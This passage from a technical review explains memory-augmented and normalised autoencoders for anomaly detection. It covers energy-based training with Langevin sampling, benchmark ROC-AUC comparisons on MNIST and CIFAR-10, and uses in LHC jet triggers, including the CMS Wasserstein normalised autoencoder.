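Yoon and colleagues raise the opposite objection, that a memory also limits how well the network generalises to new normal inputs. In the example above, normal inputs with the codes (0.8, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.3) would have identical reconstructions, because the weights depend only on a code's direction. They could not test the design by Gong and colleagues because its training code was unavailable, so their results are only indirect evidence about memories. They tested a vector-quantised VAE, which replaces each code with the nearest entry in a learned list. With one MNIST digit at a time as the anomaly,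 its average ROC-AUC was 0.736, compared with 0.677 for a plain autoencoder and 0.839 for an ordinary VAE.

*Video Anomaly Detection with Semantics-Aware Information Bottleneck* (2025) shows a video in which a memory-based detector scored normal frames higher and abnormal frames lower than the paper's own method did. This fits both objections, but it is a single example.

### Newer uses of memory

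Researchers continue to use memories in new fields. *MemNMF* (Saengthong and Shinozaki, 2026) detects faulty machines from their sound. It reduces each recording to a smooth outline of its frequencies and rebuilds it from typical normal outlines. The simpler input alone improved a standard autoencoder, and the memory improved detection further, especially in noise. In astronomy, *Prospecting MeerKAT Continuum Data for Enigmatic Radio Sources* (2026) reports that memory autoencoders were the best single model in an earlier comparison by Brand and colleagues.

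Other work deals with data that are unlabelled or spread across several sites. *GTHNA* (2025) looks for unusual members of a network, such as a social network, without a clean set of normal examples. It updates the memory only from members with low reconstruction errors, which carries the same risk as updating during use. *Federated Attention Autoencoders with a Stochastic Aggregation Scheme for Anomaly Detection* (2026) covers federated learning, where several sites train a shared model without pooling their data. Standard methods for combining the sites' models leave out the memory, so the paper proposes new methods.

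A detector can also work without a decoder. *Normality Prior Guided Multi-Semantic Fusion Network for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2025) includes a module that stores image features from normal examples and measures how far a test image's features are from them. This avoids the risk of a decoder reproducing the anomaly, but detection then depends on whether the features capture the defect.

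*RcAE* (2025) still uses reconstruction but applies an autoencoder repeatedly. It presents a theorem that the average error on anomalies is at least $\alpha$ times the smallest distance between normal and anomalous data. However, $\alpha$ only has to be positive, so this bound alone does not show that anomalies have higher errors than normal images.

### Reconstruction error as an energy

The normalised autoencoder by Yoon and colleagues changes the training objective instead of the path between encoder and decoder. It treats the reconstruction error $E(x)$ as an energy, a quantity that is low for probable inputs and high for improbable ones:

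$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)/T}}{\Omega} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \Omega = \int e^{-E(x)/T}\,dx$$

The temperature $T$ sets how quickly probability falls as the error rises. Dividing by $\Omega$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the network can't assign a high probability to every input.

Training maximises the probability of the normal data, which means minimising the average of

$$-\log p(x) = \frac{E(x)}{T} + \log\Omega$$

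The first term is the usual autoencoder loss. To find the effect of the second, differentiate with respect to the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\Omega = \frac{1}{\Omega}\int \nabla_\theta\, e^{-E(x)/T}\,dx = -\frac{1}{T}\int p(x)\,\nabla_\theta E(x)\,dx$$

The last integral is an average over inputs $x'$ drawn from the model's own distribution. The full gradient is therefore

$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x')\big]\Big)$$

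Gradient descent lowers the error on normal data and raises it on the model's samples. The two effects cancel when the samples have the same distribution as the normal data.

Suppose only three inputs are possible and $T=1$. Input A is normal and has an error of 0.1. B and C are anomalies with errors of 0.1 and 2. The model gives A and B a probability of 0.465 each, and C a probability of 0.07. The loss changes by 0.535 per unit of A's error, −0.465 per unit of B's and −0.07 per unit of C's. Training therefore lowers A's error and raises B's, but has little effect on C's, which is already high.

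Normalisation directly opposes out-of-bounds reconstruction. If the network reconstructs a distant point well, that point has a high probability, so it should appear among the samples, and training then raises its error. Along the line where PCA reconstructs everything perfectly, the error is zero out to infinity. A network that did the same would have an infinite normalisation constant $\Omega$, so it wouldn't define a probability distribution.

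For a linear autoencoder with at least as many latent dimensions as inputs, Yoon and colleagues show that this training fits a Gaussian with the covariance of the data. It follows that

$$E(x) = \frac{T}{2}\,D_M(x)^2$$

where $D_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance of the input from the mean. In the earlier example with ten inputs, the linear VAE had a lower error on a point five standard deviations along the main axis than on typical normal data. With the normalised version, the point's squared distance is 25, compared with an average of 10 for normal points, and it exceeds the 1% threshold of about 23.

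### Finding inputs that are too easy to reconstruct

Drawing samples is the difficult part. Yoon and colleagues use Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves an input towards a lower error and adds some random noise $\varepsilon_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\nabla_x E(x_t) + \sigma\varepsilon_t$$

With enough small steps, the sampler's starting point would not matter. But only a few dozen steps are practical during training, so a sampler that starts from normal examples stays near them and misses distant points with low reconstruction error. Starting from where the previous samples ended is also unreliable, because the samples can all gather in a few places.

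Yoon and colleagues therefore start with Langevin steps in the latent space, moving towards codes whose decoded images have low errors. They then decode the result and continue with steps in image space. Bouman and Heskes recommend a similar search for low-error points in a trained network, but here training also raises the error at those points.

The sampler's starting point made a large difference. When Yoon and colleagues left out one MNIST digit at a time as the anomaly, the average ROC-AUC was 0.955 with this method, 0.679 when the sampler started from normal examples, and 0.682 when it continued from previous samples. The last two were hardly better than the plain autoencoder's 0.677.

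The next table compares reconstruction errors from networks with the same architecture.

| Normal data | Anomalies | Plain autoencoder | VAE | Normalised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits except 1 | 1 | 0.131 | 0.391 | 0.919 |
| Digits except 9 | 9 | 0.537 | 0.721 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flat grey | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.175 | 0.191 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.655 | 0.662 | 0.887 |
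| CIFAR-10 | Clothing | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.819 |

The largest gains were on simple images, which the other autoencoders reconstructed better than normal images. All of these images are at most 32 by 32 pixels, and the tests did not include small defects in otherwise normal images.

### Simple jets among complicated ones

Particle physicists have a similar problem with simple anomalies. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. Jets from light quarks and gluons, called QCD jets, usually have one core, while those from top quarks can have several. A plain autoencoder trained on QCD jets can detect top-quark jets, but detecting QCD jets with one trained on top-quark jets is much harder.

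How well VAEs detect anomalies also depends heavily on their settings. In *Challenges for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics*, Fraser, Homiller and colleagues (2021) trained VAEs on QCD jets and found that the best settings for detecting one kind of anomalous jet were not the best for another. This is a problem for physicists looking for unknown particles, because they can't tune a VAE for each possibility.

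Dillon, Favaro and colleagues (2022), in *A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers*, tested normalised training in both directions on images of simulated jets.

| Normal data | Anomalies | ROC-AUC before normalised training | ROC-AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCD jets | Top-quark jets | 0.875 | 0.91 |
| Top-quark jets | QCD jets | 0.579 | 0.89 |

When top-quark jets were the normal data and the threshold was set to catch 20% of the QCD jets, false alarms fell from one in 12 normal jets to one in 350. But some QCD jets still had reconstruction errors typical of top-quark jets.

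The results also depended on how the researchers scaled the brightness of the images. In a harder test with two kinds of hypothetical dark-matter jets, one scaling favoured jets with fewer particles and another favoured jets with more structure. Dillon and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable for a score based on probability density, because rescaling the data changes the density.

### Unstable training

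*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, from the CMS experiment at the LHC, describes a task on which a plain autoencoder failed. The normal data were simulated jets from collisions that produce top quarks, and the anomalies were hypothetical jets containing some invisible particles. The autoencoder's ROC-AUC ended near 0.5, the level of random guessing, even when the researchers reduced the latent dimension from six to two.

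Normalised training did better but was unstable. Its loss is the average error on normal data minus the average error on samples. Once the error on normal data stopped falling, the network could still lower the loss by raising the error on samples without limit. Exact sampling would counter this by finding new inputs with low errors, but the sampler took only ten steps per batch. Both errors eventually grew out of control.

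A modified loss stopped this divergence, but after about 4,000 epochs the ROC-AUC began to fall. The network had started to reconstruct a region larger than the one containing the normal data. The average errors on data and samples remained equal, so the loss could not be used to decide when to stop training.

The CMS researchers found a better signal in the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the samples would have to move to match the normal data. It rose when detection began to get worse. They then trained the network to minimise this distance directly, and detection was best when the distance was lowest. The resulting model performed at least as well as the earlier normalised versions, even when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so it did not need a bottleneck.

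This method may be hard to apply to images. With $d$ numbers per input, the error in estimating the Wasserstein distance from $n$ examples can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$. Halving the error could then take $2^8$, or 256, times as many examples for the jets, which had only eight numbers each, and $2^{784}$ times as many for 784-pixel MNIST images. The CMS researchers suggest an approximation that averages distances along single directions, but they leave high-dimensional tests to future work.

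### Data, computing and tuning

Gong and colleagues found that adding a memory caused no meaningful slowdown, and that results on Ped2 changed little once the memory was large enough. A normalised autoencoder takes much longer to train. For MNIST, Yoon and colleagues take 60 sampling steps per batch, each needing at least about as much computation as an ordinary training step. One epoch takes ten minutes, so the full 50 epochs take more than eight hours for a small network. The Wasserstein version can be another ten times slower.

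The normalised autoencoder also has more settings that can be chosen badly. In a shortened test with 9 as the anomaly, its ROC-AUC was 0.957 with the standard settings, 0.839 without the latent steps, and 0.662 without fixed-length codes. It still needs a suitable latent dimension. It beat the plain autoencoder's best result with 16 to 128 dimensions but did worse than the plain autoencoder with two, four or eight.

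Both designs can train on normal data alone, but researchers often used anomalies to choose the settings. Park and colleagues tuned theirs on test videos from a related collection. Yoon and colleagues used a separate set of unfamiliar images, which is fairer because the final test contains other kinds of unfamiliar images. The CMS researchers chose their sampler settings partly by how well the model detected the hypothetical jets, although they added constraints to limit the bias. An engineer with no examples of anomalies might therefore get worse results than these studies report.

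Once trained, a normalised autoencoder is as fast as a plain one of the same size. This matters at the LHC, where the first stage of selection must keep or reject each collision within about four microseconds. CMS already uses a VAE and a convolutional autoencoder at this stage. *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026), which studies how to adjust the selection automatically, still uses a plain autoencoder with squared error as its anomaly score.
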